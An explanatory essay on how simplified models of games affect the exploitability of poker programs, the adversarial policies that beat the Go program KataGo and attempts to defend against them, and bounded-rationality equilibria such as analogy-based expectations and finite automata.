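Some programs save memory by forgetting earlier observations, but Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues note in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* that some solution methods then lose their guarantees. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) and *KrwEmd* (2025) both found that programs group hands better if they keep some of this history. Of two hands with the same prospects, one may have been strong from the start and the other improved by a late card. A player will usually have bet differently on them,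 and the opponent has seen those bets.

Merging many situations into one is sometimes harmless. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) tested a bidding game called Oshi-Zumo, in which up to 625 situations can look the same from public information alone. Its results suggest that a player has little need to tell them apart.

### Why a finer abstraction can be worse

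Poker researchers used additional memory to solve finer abstractions, expecting stronger strategies. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy. In one of their examples, a player chooses A or B while her opponent chooses a, b, c or d. The table shows what she wins.

| | a | b | c | d |
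|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Her equilibrium strategy is to play B eight times in nine, which guarantees an average of 5.33. If her model includes only the opponent's moves a and b, any strategy that plays B at least five times in eight looks optimal, with a guaranteed payoff of 7. The true equilibrium strategy is one of these, and the worst of them has an exploitability of only 1.6 in the full game.

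If she adds move c to her model, the only strategy that looks optimal is to play B six times in 11. It seems to guarantee 6.4, but the opponent can hold her to 3.3 by playing d, so its exploitability is 2.1. Adding c makes her model more accurate but her strategy worse, because it gives her a reason to play A more often while the model still lacks d, the opponent's best reply to A.

Adding more of her own moves to her model can do the same. If the model contains only B and c, she plays B and always gets at least 5. If she adds A, she switches to it because it yields 8 against c, but she can then get as little as 0.

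Waugh and colleagues found the same effect in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player has one private card, and one shared card appears after the first round of betting. The game is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In the table, "full view" means nothing is merged. In the other cases, the player knows only what the table lists about her private card and whether the shared card matches it. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller of the two fixed bets.

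| What the player knows about her card | What the model lets her opponent know about his | Exploitability (millibets per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 755.8 |
| King or not | King or not | 272.2 |
| Exact rank | Exact rank | 359.9 |
| Full view | Exact rank | 491.0 |
| Nothing | Full view | 219.3 |
| King or not | Full view | 69.0 |
| Exact rank | Full view | 55.2 |

One player had a full view of the game but planned against an opponent with a restricted view. Another knew nothing about her own card at first but planned against an opponent with a full view. The first player was more than twice as exploitable as the second, because her strategy took advantage of blind spots that a real opponent wouldn't have.

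Waugh and colleagues prove that refining a player's own view of the game cannot increase her exploitability if her opponent in the model can play any strategy from the full game. She is then maximising her true worst-case payoff, and a finer view only adds strategies to choose from. But solving a game with even one unrestricted player usually takes too much computation.

Allowing more bet sizes also had mixed effects on exploitability in a no-limit version of Leduc hold'em. Exploitability was 238 millibets when both players could bet only all their chips. It rose to 373 when both could also make a pot-sized bet, and fell to 94 when half-pot and double-pot bets were added as well.

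Despite these reversals, finer abstractions should give better strategies in most cases, according to *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). In Brown and Sandholm's experiments on larger poker games, reported in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), the strategy taken directly from the abstract game became less exploitable each time they increased the number of card groups. But a designer who can't measure exploitability in the full game has no guarantee that a particular refinement will help.

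### How exploitable were the best poker programs?

Calculating the exploitability of a full no-limit strategy is impractical. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) therefore introduces Local Best Response, an opponent that finds a lower bound on exploitability. It has access to the probability that the program being tested will take each action with each possible hand. After every action, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the program's possible hands, then chooses the best action assuming nobody will bet again. Since it plays by the normal rules, a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

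Local Best Response won far more from two of the top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition than they would have lost by folding every hand. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of two forced bets that start each hand. A player who always folds loses 1,000 when she posts the big blind and 500 when she posts the small one, an average of 750 per hand. Local Best Response won at least 4,020 per hand from Slumbot, which came second, and at least 3,302 from Act1, which came third.

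The competition did not show this, because its top three programs beat each other by less than 24 per hand. They had similar designs, and none was built to look for the others' weaknesses. Slumbot also finished ahead of Act1, although Act1 seemed less exploitable.

Most of the loss came from grouping cards, since Local Best Response won nearly as much, and sometimes more, when it used only bet sizes in the programs' models. Lisý and Bowling then tested a program that distinguished every hand but modelled very few bet sizes. Local Best Response lost 536 per hand when limited to those sizes, but won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 bets. Modelling fewer bet sizes had freed memory to distinguish every hand, but it made bet sizes the program's main weakness.

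### Solving the game again during play

A program can reduce these weaknesses by making a rough plan for the whole game, then calculating a more detailed plan for the situation it reaches. This is difficult because the right plan for that situation depends on what the opponent could have gained in other situations.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which only the first player sees how a coin landed. She can sell the coin, gaining $0.50 if it landed heads or losing $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise she lets the second player guess, and wins $1 if he is wrong or loses $1 if he is right. He should guess heads a quarter of the time, because then she can't gain by letting him guess instead of selling, and she averages zero. If the two sale values were swapped, he should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing stage would be the same.

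Suppose his rough plan assumes that she lets him guess on three-quarters of heads and half of tails. When she lets him guess, he will think heads is 60 per cent likely and always guess heads. She can then sell whenever the coin lands heads and let him guess whenever it lands tails, for an average of $0.75.

A safer method gives the opponent an extra option in the new calculation, which is to take whatever she could have earned against the old plan in that situation. The new plan must then leave her no better off than before, whatever private information she holds. The table shows the exploitability of several methods in a simplified form of hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

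| Method | 200 card groups | 2,000 card groups | 30,000 card groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough plan only | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| New plan that trusts the rough plan | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| New plan with the extra option | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Brown and Sandholm's best method | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

Relying on the rough plan often worked well, but in one case it made the program nearly ten times as exploitable. Brown and Sandholm's best method gives up part of the safety guarantee and instead estimates what the opponent could earn if both sides played well.

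The same approach lets a program calculate a specific response to an unexpected bet instead of rounding it to a familiar size. These methods were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at this form of poker. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) later made them practical even early in a hand.

DeepStack, a program developed at about the same time, re-solves part of the game before every action. It looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. DeepStack beat 33 professional players by an average of 492 per hand over about 45,000 hands, and Local Best Response lost more than 350 per hand to it. These results are encouraging but don't prove that DeepStack has no serious weakness. Local Best Response had also lost to Lisý and Bowling's full-card program when it could use only that program's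 bet sizes, although a perfect opponent with the same restriction would have won 90 per hand.

### An attack on a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. Unlike in poker, both players can see the full state of the game. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

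In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with weak ones and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

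They trained another adversary against the protected version, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

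Even amateurs could beat the adversary, so its success against KataGo came from a specific weakness in KataGo, not from general skill at Go. A program that trains by playing itself rarely meets an opponent who deliberately builds around a ring, so misjudging rings rarely makes it lose during training. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. If so, the network's abstraction leaves out a detail that matters, but the experiments don't establish exactly which positions it treats as the same.

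### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against an updated KataGo that searched about 4,000 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant areas directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

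| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table used some form of ring. The differences between them would hardly matter to a human player, but a program that had learned to handle one version often failed against the next. Since the transformer was also vulnerable, the convolutional design can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play is a cause. They also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and lost as a result.

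The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that finding varied attacks with less computing power might eventually produce a robust program.

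### Does an attacker need special access?

We could object that ordinary opponents don't have this much access. The Go adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position and play against a copy that never learned from its losses. Local Best Response was given the exact probability of every action a poker program might take.

In Go, the ring adversary needed this access to find the weakness but not to exploit it. It had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of those of its actual opponents.

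People did much better, because they could adapt. Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players later used the same strategy to beat several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

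However, people had used KataGo since 2019 with no known case of this attack, so it was evidently hard to find without a systematic search. Once someone had published the games, keeping a program's code secret offered little protection.

The objection is stronger for poker. In 2015, professionals beat Claudico, another program based on abstraction, by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This is a large margin in poker, but far below the thousands that Local Best Response won from similar programs. Local Best Response needs probabilities for every possible hand, which a person at the table can't observe. A Go player only has to remember how to build a ring.

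### When both players simplify

In many games, neither side has a complete model of the other. Philippe Jehiel proposed an equilibrium for such players in *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2005). Each player groups the situations in which others must move, learns only the average behaviour in each group, and chooses the best response to those averages. Each average is correct for its group but may be wrong for individual situations within it.

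Suppose Anna and Ben take turns to decide whether to take the money on offer, which ends the game, or pass.

| Turn | If this player takes the money | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | £4 | £1 |
| 2 | Ben | £2 | £8 |
| 3 | Anna | £16 | £4 |
| 4 | Ben | £8 | £32 |
| – | Nobody | £64 | £16 |

If both reason perfectly, Ben will take the money on turn 4, so Anna should take it on turn 3, so Ben should take it on turn 2, and so Anna takes £4 at once. But suppose Anna puts both of Ben's turns in one class. If he always passes on turn 2 and takes the money on turn 4, she learns that he passes half the time. On turn 3 she therefore expects 0.5 × £64 + 0.5 × £8 = £36 from passing, more than the £16 she would get by taking the money. The game then always reaches turn 4, where Ben takes £32 and Anna gets £8.

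Anna makes a mistake on turn 3 every time, and it costs her £8. Yet both players do better than if they had reasoned perfectly. *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* offers this as a new explanation of why people often pass many times in such games.

In a zero-sum game, the same kind of reasoning only benefits the other side. Jehiel and Koessler (2008), in *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations*, showed that it can lead people to accept bets that fully rational players would refuse. Suppose a bet pays Anna £5 from Ben if a coin landed heads and costs her £3 if it landed tails, and Ben has already seen the coin. He agrees to bet only when it landed tails. If Anna knows that he agrees half the time, but doesn't connect this with how the coin landed, she values each bet at £1 and loses £3 every time they bet.

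These results depend on how the players form their classes. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) considers explaining how they do so one of the next steps for the theory.

### When a limit makes a promise credible

A player can also have too little memory to carry out a complicated strategy. In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein modelled such players as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines the next state.

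Suppose two firms choose in each of ten rounds whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Firms with unlimited memory will not cooperate in the last round, because nothing follows it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round, or in any earlier one, so each gets 10 in total.

A machine with two states can cooperate until the other firm fails to, then refuse for the rest of the game. If both firms use this machine, each gets 30. A firm could get 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and refusing in the tenth, but it would need ten states to count the rounds. With only two states, the most it can get by being the first to refuse is 16. Since neither firm can plan to refuse only in the last round, both can safely cooperate.

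If only one firm is limited to this machine, the other can get 32 by refusing in the last round. The limited firm still gets 27, far more than the 10 it would get if both had unlimited memory. But the other firm has to know about the limit, because it has no reason to trust a partner that it believes can count to ten.

Cooperation is more fragile if players prefer to use less memory. In Rubinstein's model, players prefer the machine with fewer states when two machines earn the same payoff. As long as both firms cooperate, neither uses the state that punishes a refusal, so each would save memory by removing that state. The other firm could then refuse to cooperate without being punished.
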